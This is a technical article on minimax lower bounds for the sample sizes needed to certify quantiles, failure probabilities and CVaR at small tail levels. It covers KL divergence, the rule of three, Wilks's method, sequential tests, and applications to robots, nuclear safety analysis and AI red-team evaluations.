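# Minimax lower bounds on the samples needed to certify quantiles and CVaR at small tail levels

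## What it means to certify a tail risk from samples

A tail-risk certificate is a statement, based on test data, that a system's worst outcomes stay within a stated limit. Because the data are finite, the statement can be false, so the issuer sets the maximum allowed probability of a false certificate in advance. Finance has long set limits on rare losses, and Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) noted in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* that industry regulations already included one measure of such losses. More recently, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* how many failed attempts at the steps of a dangerous task a developer must collect before certifying that an AI agent will rarely complete it. In both fields, the outcomes that matter are rare, so most tests do not produce them, and an unsafe system quite often produces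 the same disaster-free record as a safe one.

In the usual mathematical model, each use of the system produces a loss L between 0 and a maximum B. Losses from different uses are independent draws from one unknown distribution P. A tester observes n of them, and the question is how large n must be to certify the tail risk.

### Exceedance probability, quantile and CVaR

Consider two warehouse robots, X and Y, and let the loss be the damage each does in a shift, in thousands of dollars. Robot X does no damage in 90% of shifts, damage of 10 in 8%, and damage of 100 in the remaining 2%. Robot Y does no damage in 90% of shifts and damage of 10 in the other 10%. The worst 5% of shifts are the ones under study, so the tail level α is 0.05. (Safety work often needs an α nearer one in a million, but 0.05 keeps the arithmetic short.)

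The exceedance probability of a threshold t is the chance that the loss is above t. At t = 0 it is 0.10 for both robots, but at t = 10 it is 0.02 for robot X and zero for robot Y.

The quantile at level α, called value-at-risk (VaR) in finance, is the smallest threshold that the loss exceeds with probability at most α. Any threshold below 10 is too low for both robots, because each robot's loss exceeds it in 10% of shifts. A threshold of 10 is high enough, so both robots have a quantile of 10, even though robot X occasionally causes a loss of 100. Rockafellar and Uryasev regarded it as a very serious shortcoming of VaR that it doesn't measure the losses beyond the threshold. VaR can also jump when α changes slightly. If α falls from 0.02 to 0.019, robot X's quantile rises from 10 to 100.

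Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, also known as expected shortfall, is the average loss over the worst fraction α of outcomes. For robot X the worst 5% of shifts consist of the 2% that cost 100 and another 3% that cost 10, so

CVaR = (0.02 × 100 + 0.03 × 10) / 0.05 = 46.

For robot Y every shift in the worst 5% costs 10, and the CVaR is 10.

| | Robot X | Robot Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of loss 0 / 10 / 100 | 0.90 / 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.90 / 0.10 / 0 |
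| Exceedance probability at t = 10 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Quantile at α = 0.05 | 10 | 10 |
| CVaR at α = 0.05 | 46 | 10 |

The calculation for robot X counts only some of the shifts with a loss of exactly 10. These make up 8% of all shifts, and the worst 5% has room for only 3 of those 8 percentage points. For continuous losses, CVaR is the mean loss given that the loss reaches the quantile, and textbooks often describe it this way. That description is wrong here, where the mean over all shifts with a loss of 10 or more is 28 and the mean over shifts with a loss strictly above 10 is 100. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that CVaR lies between these two means, and strictly between them when, as here, the tail includes only part of the probability at the quantile.

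A second formula avoids the trouble. Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced it in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* and later extended it to general losses:

CVaR = inf over t of { t + E[(L − t)+] / α },

where (L − t)+ is the amount by which the loss exceeds t, or zero if it does not. For robot X the expression equals 56 at t = 0, 46 at t = 10, 52 at t = 20 and 100 at t = 100. The minimum is 46, at the quantile. The reason is easy to see. Raising t by one unit costs one unit and saves P(L > t)/α units, so the increase pays for itself as long as the exceedance probability is above α, and stops paying at the quantile. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, note that this version holds without any continuity assumption, whereas the conditional mean needs care.

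Proofs of lower bounds rely on one special case, a system that loses B with some probability p no larger than α and otherwise loses nothing. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (Mansouri, 2026) derives from the CVaR formula that this system's CVaR at level α is pB/α. Dividing by α magnifies the effect of the rare loss. A one-in-a-million chance of losing B adds almost nothing to the average loss, but it gives a CVaR of B at the one-in-a-million level.

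Tail risks are hard to measure because only about nα of n samples fall in the worst fraction α. This expected tail count is a better guide than n to how much a tester knows. At α = 0.05, a hundred shifts include about five informative ones. Mansouri shows that changing a single observation can move the CVaR computed from a sample by B/(nα), up to a maximum of B. With B = 100 and a hundred shifts, one shift can move the answer by 20. At a tail level of one in a million, changing one observation in a test series shorter than a million can move the computed CVaR across the whole range from 0 to B.

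### Two numbers called "confidence level"

A certificate involves two small probabilities, and the literature uses "confidence level" for both. The tail level α determines which outcomes count. The certificate error δ is the largest permitted probability of issuing a certificate when the risk exceeds the limit, and the confidence in the certificate is 1 − δ. A claim that a robot is "safe at the 99.9% level" could mean that the worst one in a thousand shifts stays within the limit (α = 0.001) or that the chance of a false certificate is at most one in a thousand (δ = 0.001). Either reading leaves the other probability unspecified.

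The term "confidence level" has two meanings in this literature. Rockafellar and Uryasev use it for the number that specifies the tail, such as 0.95 or 0.99. In one theorem of *Learning with CVaR-based feedback under potentially heavy tails* (2020), the "confidence level" δ is instead the chance that the statistical bound fails, and a separate "risk level" α appears beside it. Papers also specify the same tail with different numbers. *Hidden Tails* (2026) writes α = 0.95 for the worst 5% of losses, where Mulumudi and colleagues would write 0.05. For the worst one in a million, some authors write 0.999999 and others 0.000001. The symbols vary as well. δ is a large number in *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* (2026), where CVaR averages the worst 1 − δ, but a small number in *Fast Risk Certification of Candidate Trajectories under Uncertain Time-Varying Constraints* (2026). Yanambaka Venkata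 and colleagues use α for the permitted error. A reader who takes a formula from any of these works should first check how the sample count changes as each symbol shrinks.

δ limits the probability that an unsafe system gets a certificate. The probability that a certified system is unsafe can be much higher. Suppose a thousand manufacturers each submit an unsafe robot to a tester who uses δ = 0.05. About fifty robots may pass, and all fifty certificates would be false even though the tester has met the guarantee.

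### Certifying, estimating and choosing

Tail data can serve at least three purposes, which are to certify a system's risk, to estimate it, and to choose between systems. Certifying means concluding that the risk is at most some limit, here the tolerance ε, and the only error that counts is passing a system whose risk is too high. Estimating means stating the risk to within a given accuracy, so errors in both directions count. Choosing means naming the best of several systems. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) studies how to choose the systems with the highest average reward under a fixed error probability, and *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures* (2020) studies how to choose the system with the lowest CVaR.

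Choosing the better of two robots does not certify that it is safe, since it may still be dangerous. Selection can also invalidate a later certificate. If an engineer tries a hundred control programs and keeps the one with the best test record, that record probably makes the program look better than it is. *Robustness Starts with the Objective* (2026), which concerns programs that language models generate, addresses this by fixing the selected program before evaluating it on an independent sample.

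Estimation and certification are more closely related. Rogers (2018) connects them in *Information Theoretic Minimax Lower Bounds*. If two distributions have risks 2s apart, an estimator that comes within s of the true risk can tell them apart, because its estimate is nearer to the true risk than to the other one. So if there are too few samples to tell the distributions apart, there are also too few to estimate the risk to that accuracy.

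The natural way to certify a risk is to compute an upper bound U on it from the data and issue the certificate if U is at most ε. The bound is valid if, under every distribution in the assumed class, the true risk exceeds U with probability at most δ. Most of the difficulty comes from requiring this under every distribution, including those with rare, large losses that a sample can miss. For example, the probability that a hundred shifts of robot X include no loss of 100 is 0.98^100, or about 13%. In that case, the CVaR computed from the sample is at most 10, while the true value is 46. The bound in *Robustness Starts with the Objective* allows for such cases by assigning the worst possible loss to a small top fraction of outcomes that the sample may have missed.

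Validity alone is easy to achieve. The bound U = B is never wrong and requires no tests, and a tester who refuses every application never issues a false certificate. A minimum sample count is meaningful only if the tester must also pass some safe system. So let P0 be a safe distribution and let γ be the largest acceptable probability of refusing it. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues include a similar requirement in their definition of a valid evaluator, which must eventually certify a system whose probability of success at every dangerous step is zero but may return "unresolved" for other safe systems. Because this requirement is weak, a lower bound derived from it is stronger, since it also applies to testers who must meet this requirement and more.

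### Minimax bounds and KL divergence

Rogers describes minimax analysis as a game in which a player chooses a statistical procedure. An adversary who knows the procedure and the number of samples then chooses the distribution on which it does worst. A minimax lower bound is a number of samples below which the player loses whatever procedure they choose. A two-point argument proves such a bound by restricting the adversary to two distributions, a safe P0 and an unsafe P1, that no procedure can reliably tell apart using n samples.

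The objection that a worst-case bound may be irrelevant to an ordinary system is much weaker for certificates than for many other statistical problems. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, distinguish lower bounds that hold for some well-chosen hard problem from those that hold for every problem, and prefer the latter. A tester issuing a certificate has to collect the required samples even when the system is P0, which may be perfectly harmless, because the tester does not know that it is P0 and has promised not to pass the harmful P1. The tester can avoid this requirement only with grounds for excluding P1 from the class of possible distributions, and that exclusion is an assumption that the n samples cannot supply.

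How many samples P0 costs depends on how much it resembles P1, and the right measure of resemblance is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For distributions over a list of outcomes x it is

KL(P0, P1) = Σ P0(x) ln( P0(x) / P1(x) ).

The ratio inside the logarithm is the likelihood of an observation under P0 divided by its likelihood under P1. The divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio over observations drawn from P0, so it measures the average evidence per sample for P0 against P1. It is zero when the distributions are identical and infinite when P0 can produce something that P1 cannot.

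For the robots, let P0 be Y and P1 be X. A shift without damage is equally likely under both, so it contributes nothing to the divergence. A loss of 10 has probability 0.10 under Y and 0.08 under X, so the divergence is 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.08), or about 0.022. In the opposite direction the divergence is infinite, because one loss of 100 proves that the robot is not Y. This asymmetry is typical of tail risks. A single disaster can show that a system is unsafe, but evidence that a system is safe builds up slowly because each uneventful shift adds very little.

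### The two-point inequality

Suppose a rule certifies P0 with probability at least 1 − γ and certifies P1 with probability at most δ, where δ is smaller than 1 − γ. Then

n ≥ kl(1 − γ, δ) / KL(P0, P1).

Here kl(a, b) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities a and b:

kl(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln( (1 − a)/(1 − b) ).

The result is a special case of what Garivier and colleagues call the fundamental inequality, which applies when a player samples from several sources. With a single source, the derivation takes three steps.

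The joint probability of n independent losses is the product of their individual probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the KL divergence between the distributions of the full sample under P0 and P1 is n × KL(P0, P1).

The verdict contains no more evidence for distinguishing P0 from P1 than the record it is based on. Suppose a rule issues a certificate with probability a under P0 and b under P1. Among the records that lead to a certificate, the average under P0 of ln(P0/P1) is at least ln(a/b). This follows from applying Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, to P1/P0. The same holds for the records that lead to a refusal, with 1 − a and 1 − b in place of a and b. Weighting the two inequalities by a and 1 − a and adding them gives n × KL(P0, P1) ≥ kl(a, b). The bound also holds for rules that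 use private randomness, because that randomness has the same distribution under P0 and P1.

The quantity kl(a, b) grows as a and b move apart. By the two requirements, a is at least 1 − γ and b is at most δ, so kl(a, b) is at least kl(1 − γ, δ). Dividing by KL(P0, P1) gives the inequality.

When γ = 0, so that the rule always passes P0, the second term of kl vanishes and kl(1, δ) = ln(1/δ). The inequality becomes

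n ≥ ln(1/δ) / KL(P0, P1).

A tester who wants to pass robot Y every time and robot X at most 5% of the time therefore needs at least ln(20)/0.0223 shifts, which rounds up to 135. If the tester may refuse robot Y one time in ten, the minimum falls to 107.

The adversary can do better than robot X. Suppose ε = 20, so a robot is unsafe if its CVaR exceeds 20. Let robot Y have a fraction q of its shifts, harmless and mildly damaging alike, replaced by shifts that cost 100. The divergence is then −ln(1 − q), which is close to q when q is small, and the CVaR is 10 + 1800q. At q = 0.02, robot Y has the same CVaR as robot X but is harder to detect, and the bound rises from 135 to 149. The adversary can also lower q until the CVaR is just above 20, which happens near q = 0.0056 and raises the bound to 538. In two-point arguments, the strongest bound generally comes from the unsafe distribution that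 is hardest to detect.

Rogers proves another version of the inequality, in which a test with both error probabilities at most δ needs n ≥ ln(1/(8δ))/KL(P0, P1). It has the same form but a worse constant. At δ = 0.05 the numerator is 0.92, compared with 2.65 for kl(0.95, 0.05), and the bound is trivial when δ ≥ 1/8.

Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear can save samples. Kaufmann and colleagues recall that Wald's sequential test of 1945, when deciding between two fully known bell curves, needs on average about a quarter of the samples that the best fixed-size test needs. But their change-of-distribution lemma also covers tests in which the tester decides when to stop based on the data, with the expected number of samples in place of n. The lemma assumes that P0 and P1 can produce the same observations, which is false when P0 never fails and P1 sometimes does. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues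 therefore prove that case directly, from the probability that an unsafe system produces a failure-free record. Early stopping does save samples when the system is unsafe, because the tester can stop at the first disaster, but a safe system never produces one.

The bound depends on δ through ln(1/δ), which grows by a factor of about 2.5 when δ is cut a hundredfold, from 0.05 to 0.0005. It depends on the tail level α through the divergence. If an unsafe system differs from a safe one only in a fraction of outcomes comparable to α, the divergence per sample is of order α, so cutting α a hundredfold multiplies the required number of tests by about a hundred.

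## How many samples certify a quantile or a failure probability

Certifying a quantile is equivalent to certifying a failure probability. Suppose a test fails if its loss exceeds a fixed limit ℓ. Then the quantile at level α is at most ℓ exactly when the failure probability is at most α. Mendizábal Sanz (2024), in *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis*, a book from Spain's nuclear regulator, calls methods for bounding quantiles and methods for bounding exceedance probabilities dual, because any method of one kind yields one of the other. How far a loss exceeds ℓ doesn't matter here, so the results of n tests can be summarized by the number of failures, k.

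### The minimum for any valid rule

Let P0 be a safe system, and suppose that a rule passes it with probability 1 − γ after n tests. An adversary can build an unsafe system out of P0 by replacing a fraction p of its outcomes, with p just above α, by the largest possible loss B. The new system fails with probability at least p. But with probability (1 − p)^n none of the replacements turns up in n tests, and the record then looks exactly like one from P0, so the rule certifies it as readily as it certifies P0. The chance of a false certificate is therefore at least (1 − γ)(1 − p)^n, and a valid rule must keep this at or below δ. Letting p fall towards α gives

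n ≥ ln((1 − γ)/δ) / (−ln(1 − α)).

For a rule that always passes P0, γ is zero and the bound becomes

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − α)) ≈ ln(1/δ)/α.

The approximation is very good, overstating the exact bound by about one and a half tests at δ = 0.05, whatever the tail level. Letting the tester refuse P0 one time in ten hardly reduces the number of tests needed, since the numerator only falls from 3.00 to 2.89. The number of failures expected from a system exactly at the limit, nα, has to be about 3 at δ = 0.05 and about 4.6 at δ = 0.01 before the absence of failures is good evidence that a system is not at the limit.

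The zero-failure test attains this minimum. It certifies a system only if none of the n trials fails, so a system with failure probability p above α passes with probability (1 − p)^n, which is less than (1 − α)^n. Rounding the bound up to a whole number gives the required counts.

| Tail level α | Tests at δ = 0.05 | Tests at δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 459 |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 |
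| 10⁻⁵ | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 29,957,322 | 46,051,700 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 299,573,226 | 460,517,017 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 2,995,732,273 | 4,605,170,184 |

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) gives the same figure of about three billion runs for a program that must fail less than once in a billion uses.

A tester can bound the quantile itself without choosing ℓ in advance by taking the largest observed loss as the upper bound U. This bound is too low only if all n losses fall below the true quantile q. The loss exceeds any given threshold below q with probability greater than α, so a single loss falls below q with probability at most 1 − α, and all n do so with probability at most (1 − α)^n. This argument holds for any loss distribution. The largest loss is at most ℓ exactly when no test fails, so the two rules always give the same result for ℓ.

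### The rule of three and Wilks's 59 runs

Engineers and doctors have often used this formula, in many cases under different names. *Reliability-Confidence Combinations for Small-Sample Tests of Aerospace Ordnance Items* (Benedict, 1968) traces it to Western Electric and Bell Telephone engineers of the 1920s, who inspected small samples of incoming components. Benedict studied explosive devices for spacecraft, which work only once, so a tested device can't be flown. Showing that one type of device works 99.9% of the time takes about 1,200 tests, even with a lenient δ of 0.30, and Benedict thought this too expensive in many cases.

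Benedict also calculated that, under a uniform prior on the failure rate, the probability that the rate exceeds α after n clean tests is (1 − α)^(n+1), so the prior has the same effect as exactly one more clean test.

Solving the formula for the failure probability gives an upper limit of 1 − δ^(1/n) after n tests without a failure. At δ = 0.05 this is slightly below 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in a series of more than 30 patients. At n = 30 the rule gives 10% and the exact limit is 9.5%.

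Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the exact limit to collections of prompts that try to draw harmful answers from AI models. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or one in 174. With 2,100 prompts, the limit is one in 701. A model whose true rate is one in a thousand gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts 59% of the time. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) uses the same limit to plan an audit of software that flags AI-written text. Certifying that the software wrongly flags fewer than one in a thousand human documents requires testing 2,995 of them with no false alerts. The paper adds that the limit doesn't predict zero errors afterwards.

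The required sample size counts lifetimes tested, so under some assumptions a tester can use fewer devices and run each one longer. *Sample size required for no failures*, from the Python package `reliability`, gives the example of LEDs that must survive a lifetime of a million on/off cycles with 99.9% reliability. The test again needs 2,995 LEDs, or 999 if each runs for three lifetimes. The total number of lifetimes tested barely changes, and the smaller figure assumes that an LED is no more likely to fail in its third lifetime than in its first.

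The version used in nuclear safety comes from the statistician Samuel Wilks. Walter Shewhart, a founder of industrial quality control, had asked how to find an interval that would cover a stated share of a product's measurements with a stated confidence. In 1941 Wilks showed that, for any continuous distribution, values from the sorted sample could serve as the ends of such an interval. (An upper bound doesn't require continuity, as the argument above shows.) With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the largest of 59 values is a valid upper bound on the quantile. A sample of 58 is just too small, since 0.95^58 is 0.0510 and 0.95^59 is 0.0485. *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* (Pál and Makai, 2005) uses 58 but notes that practitioners use 59.

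In reactor analysis, each of the 59 values comes from one run of an accident simulation with the uncertain inputs drawn at random. The value might be the peak temperature of the metal around the fuel after a loss of coolant. Mendizábal Sanz's history of the regulations describes how the early US rules for such simulations specified only one of the two probabilities in a certificate. In 1989 the rules began to accept realistic simulations if they met the limits "with a high level of probability". A guide from the same year set that level at 95% but gave no confidence level to account for the limited number of runs. Regulators began to ask explicitly for both numbers only after GRS, a German safety company, had made Wilks's method popular.

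The rule requires only 59 runs at a tail level of one in twenty because that tail is large. At one in a million, it requires the 2,995,731 runs listed in the table.

### How often a safe system passes

These counts are the minimum for a valid test, but they don't ensure that a system that meets the limit is likely to pass. A system whose true failure probability is a fraction r of the limit α passes the zero-failure test with probability (1 − rα)^n, or about δ^r. At δ = 0.05, a system that fails at half the permitted rate passes only about 22% of the time. So a developer could run three million tests on a system that fails half as often as a one-in-a-million standard permits, and most likely fail to certify it. A system that fails at a tenth of the permitted rate passes 74% of the time. To pass 90% of the time, a system must be about 28 times better than the limit, or about 44 times better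 if δ is 0.01.

Robot X from the earlier example has the same problem. Its loss exceeds 10 in 2% of shifts, well within a 5% limit, but only 30% of 59-shift samples contain no such loss. In the other 70%, the largest observed loss is 100, ten times the true quantile.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that regulators publish an acceptable failure probability and certify an AI system only if an upper confidence bound on its failure rate doesn't exceed that probability. The paper cites as an advantage that everyone can compute the required sample size n beforehand. This is true of the n needed for validity, but the n needed to give a good system a decent chance of passing depends on its true failure rate, which nobody knows before the test.

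### Allowing for some failures

A tester can raise the pass rate by running more tests and tolerating a few failures. The standard tool is the Clopper–Pearson upper limit. After k failures in n tests, it is the failure probability U at which k or fewer failures would have probability exactly δ:

Σ C(n, i) U^i (1 − U)^(n−i) = δ, summing i from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. With k = 0 only one term is left, (1 − U)^n = δ, and the limit reduces to the one for a clean record. The limit is valid for any n fixed in advance. If the true failure probability is p, then U falls below p only when the number of failures is so low that a count as low or lower has probability less than δ under p, and such low counts together have probability at most δ.

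For the quantile, tolerating k failures means using the (k + 1)-th largest loss as the upper bound instead of the largest. *Estimation of a quantile upper bound by Wilks' method*, from the documentation of the uncertainty analysis library OpenTURNS, solves the same binomial equation for either the smallest n for a chosen rank or the lowest usable rank for a given n.

A tester who planned 2,995,731 tests and saw one failure gets an upper limit of 1.58 in a million on the failure rate, which is too high to certify one in a million. A plan that allows one failure from the start needs 4.74 million tests. The table lists such plans for δ = 0.05, with the chance that a system with a true failure rate of α/2 passes each one.

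| Failures tolerated | Tests needed | Tests at α = 10⁻⁶ | Chance of passing at rate α/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/α | 3.00 million | 22% |
| 1 | 4.74/α | 4.74 million | 31% |
| 2 | 6.30/α | 6.30 million | 39% |
| 5 | 10.5/α | 10.5 million | 57% |
| 10 | 17.0/α | 17.0 million | 77% |
| 17 | 25.5/α | 25.5 million | 90% |

A fixed-size test needs 25.5/α samples to have a 90% chance of certifying a system whose true failure probability is α/2. That is about eight and a half times the minimum for a test that tolerates no failures. The test must tolerate at least seventeen failures to reach 90%. With a limit of sixteen, validity requires at least 24.3/α samples, but the system has at least a 90% chance of staying within that limit only if there are at most 23.95/α.

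The two-point inequality shows how many of these tests are unavoidable. Suppose P0 fails at rate α/2 and P1 at rate α. For small α the KL divergence between them is α(1 − ln 2)/2, or 0.153α. With γ = 0.10 and δ = 0.05 the numerator is 2.376, so any rule needs at least 15.5/α tests, five times the clean-record bound. Most of the extra tests are needed because a safe system that sometimes fails is much harder to distinguish from an unsafe one than a perfect system is.

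Approximate formulas can hide this. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) plans tests of AI systems whose true failure rate is around half the limit α, and uses the large-sample interval k/n ± z√(k/n)/√n, where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. It accepts a system if k/n is below the limit by more than the planned half-width. Such a system has k/n near α/2, so the half-width can be at most α/2, which gives n = 2z²/α, or 7.7/α. A plan of this size accepts at most three failures. A system with a true rate of α/2 passes 47% of the time, and one at the limit passes 5.2% of the time, about twice the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves on each side. Pál and Makai's table of acceptance numbers, also based on a normal approximation, has a similar problem. It accepts 108 successes in 110 runs for α = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, although a system that fails 5% of the time does at least that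 well with probability 8.3%. The exact minimum for two failures is 124 runs. Since the exact calculation is easy, there's little reason to use the approximation when k is small.

Certifying one system takes fewer samples than comparing two. Kaur calculates that 299 prompts suffice to certify a harm rate of at most 1% if none of them draws a harmful answer. Detecting that one model has half the harm rate of another, 0.5% against 1%, takes about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detection. The comparison needs more prompts because both rates are uncertain. Failing to show that a new model is safer than the old one therefore doesn't mean that neither can meet an absolute limit.

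### Stopping early

A tester who checks results as they arrive can use fewer tests on average. Under one simple rule, the tester tracks how many times more likely the results so far are at a failure rate of α/2 than at α, and certifies the system once this ratio reaches 1/δ, which is 20 when δ = 0.05. Each passed test multiplies the ratio by about 1 + α/2, and each failure halves it. If the system fails at exactly rate α, the expected value of the ratio stays at 1 however long testing continues, and if the system is worse, it falls. A non-negative quantity that behaves this way has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the rule is valid whenever testing stops.

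At α = 10⁻⁶, this rule requires 5.99 million tests if none fails, plus 1.39 million for each failure. A system with a true failure rate of α/2 is always certified eventually, after 19.5 million tests on average, which is also the minimum that the two-point inequality gives for γ = 0. If the tester adds a second threshold for giving up, set so that one in ten such systems is refused, the average falls to about 15.5 million. This is 39% below the 25.5 million of the fixed-size test and practically equal to the lower bound for γ = 0.10. Unlike the fixed-size test, a sequential test has no guaranteed maximum length and can run well beyond the average.

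The reduction in trials is even larger for bad systems. If a system's failure rate is ten times a one-in-a-million limit, the zero-failure test ends after about 100,000 trials on average instead of three million.

No stopping rule can reduce the number of tests needed when none of them fail. If a rule certifies after N tests without a failure, a system with a failure probability just above α passes all N with probability close to (1 − α)^N. This probability must be at most δ, so N must satisfy the original bound. Randomising the stopping point doesn't help. The average of (1 − α)^N must then be at most δ, and by Jensen's inequality it is at least 1 − α raised to the average of N, so the average of N still can't be lower than ln(1/δ)/(−ln(1 − α)). Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use this argument for failure-free records, and their result for a single-step task places the true minimum less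 than one test above the bound. The likelihood-ratio rule needs about twice as many tests on a failure-free record because it also certifies some records that contain failures, which uses up part of its permitted error.

A tester can safely let outcomes decide when to stop only if the rule was designed for it. Suppose a tester plans the zero-failure test with 3.00/α tests, sees one failure, and continues to 4.74/α to try to pass the one-failure test instead. Each of these two procedures has a 5% error by itself, but a system at the limit can now pass in two ways, with a combined probability of 7.6%. If the tester keeps extending the series whenever the system fails to pass, systems only slightly above the limit will nearly always pass eventually. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* therefore fixes the size of its audit before looking at any outcome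 and calls for a sequential procedure if outcomes decide when to stop. Ray and Thakkar test programs using upper limits that hold at every stopping time. They find that such limits raise the number of tests by a small factor and leave the dependence on α unchanged.

### An upper bound is not an estimate

A valid upper bound on a quantile can lie far above it. Pál and Makai drew a thousand samples of 58 values from a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail. The true quantile at α = 0.05 was 27.73. The largest value exceeded it in 949 of the samples, almost exactly as the theory predicts, but ranged from 22.62 to 132.27. Pál and Makai regard this as a weakness of the method, because repeating the analysis can easily give a higher bound. They propose counting the runs that stay below a fixed limit instead. Counting runs avoids reporting a misleading number, but because of the duality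 it doesn't make the evidence stronger. Hessling (2016), in *Sampling Variance and Bias of the Wilks Conservative Estimate of Confidence Intervals*, also disputes that the method is as efficient as it seems.

More runs and a lower rank bring the bound closer to the quantile. In *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, Hallee and Metzroth (2017) measured how far the bound exceeds the quantile for standard normal outputs, whose quantile at α = 0.05 is 1.645.

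| Value used as the bound | Runs needed (α = δ = 0.05) | Average bound | Excess over the quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 59 | 2.313 | 41% |
| Second largest | 93 | 2.115 | 29% |
| Third largest | 124 | 2.034 | 24% |
| Fourth largest | 153 | 1.989 | 21% |
| Fifth largest | 181 | 1.954 | 19% |

They recommended using the fourth largest result from 153 runs for a reactor code at Idaho National Laboratory, as a compromise between computing time and needless caution. All five bounds are equally valid, but the extra runs make it less likely that an acceptable design will be rejected.

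Estimating the quantile to within a small error in either direction is harder than bounding it from above, and the number of samples needed depends on the distribution's shape. If the loss has probability density f at the quantile, the estimate has a standard deviation of about √(α(1 − α)/n)/f in large samples. For the normal outputs above, f is 0.103, so estimating the quantile to within 0.05 with 95% probability takes about 6,900 runs, compared with 59 for a valid upper bound.

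The density f is usually small in the far tail. If losses there follow an exponential distribution, the average amount by which they exceed a high threshold is the same for every such threshold. Call this average m. Then f equals α/m, and an accuracy of s requires about 3.84(m/s)²/α samples. This count still grows as 1/α, but for an accuracy of m/10 the constant is 384, compared with only 3 for the upper bound.

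Where the density is zero, no fixed number of samples is enough to estimate the quantile accurately. If robot X has a loss of 100 in 4.9% of shifts and a loss of 10 in the rest, its quantile at α = 0.05 is 10. If the 4.9% rises to 5.1%, the quantile is 100. By the two-point inequality, telling these two robots apart with a 5% chance of error either way takes more than 63,000 shifts. If the two probabilities are 4.99% and 5.01%, it takes more than six million, and the number grows without limit as they approach 5%. The largest loss in 59 shifts is a valid upper bound on the quantile for both robots, but it is nearly always 100.

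## How many samples CVaR needs when the largest loss is known

CVaR depends on the size of the worst losses, so a CVaR certificate has to allow for the largest loss the system can cause. Suppose the tester knows this maximum, B.

As with quantiles, the hard cases are systems that nearly always do no damage. A system that loses B with probability p ≤ α, and otherwise nothing, has the CVaR of pB/α given earlier. This follows from the CVaR formula, where the expression to be minimized is, for a threshold t between 0 and B,

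t + p(B − t)/α = pB/α + t(1 − p/α).

Since p ≤ α, raising t never makes this smaller, so the minimum is pB/α, at t = 0.

### Certifying from a clean record

For such a system to have a CVaR above a limit ε, its failure probability only has to be slightly above αε/B. The clean-record argument for failure probabilities therefore applies with αε/B in place of α. For a rule that always passes some harmless system, it gives

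n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − αε/B)) ≈ B ln(1/δ)/(αε).

Fotias (2026) proved this bound for losses between 0 and 1 in *Resolution-Aware Experimental Design under Partial Identifiability*. The paper is about experiments that must distinguish rival physical models under unknown background conditions. The loss is the chance of wrongly ruling out the true model under given conditions, and the CVaR averages it over the worst fraction α of conditions. Fotias states the result for deterministic rules, but the argument also covers randomized ones.

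With α = 10⁻⁶, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, the tests must rule out a failure probability of one in ten million, which takes at least 29,957,322 tests at δ = 0.05 or 46,051,700 at δ = 0.01. This is ten times as many as a quantile needs at the same tail level, because losses of 1 in just a tenth of the worst millionth of outcomes bring the CVaR to 0.1, while a system violates the quantile limit only if bad outcomes fill the whole worst millionth.

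A zero-failure test that counts any loss above zero as a failure is valid at this minimum sample size, below which no rule is valid. Setting t = 0 in the CVaR formula shows that CVaR is at most E[L]/α, and E[L] is at most B × P(L > 0). If the CVaR is above ε, then P(L > 0) is above αε/B, so the chance of seeing no losses in n samples is below (1 − αε/B)^n.

Few real systems cause no loss whatsoever, so a more useful version fixes a threshold t below ε in advance and certifies the system if no loss exceeds t. The CVaR is then at most t + (B − t)P(L > t)/α, and the test is valid if

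n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − α(ε − t)/(B − t))).

Robot Y never does more than 10 of damage, so we set t = 10. With B = 100, ε = 20 and α = 0.05, the formula gives 538 shifts. This equals the lower bound found earlier by replacing a small fraction of robot Y's shifts with disasters, so the test can't be improved for this robot. The same holds for any system whose worst outcomes all cause the same loss t. In the one-in-a-million example, a system whose worst outcomes all cause a loss of 0.05, half the tolerance, needs 56.9 million tests instead of 30 million.

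To make use of losses of different sizes, Fotias bounds the average of αt + (L − t)+, which always lies between 0 and B and whose mean is at least α times the CVaR. The threshold t must come from separate data. With B = 1, the upper limit U on this mean is the larger solution of

kl(observed average, U) = ln(1/δ)/n,

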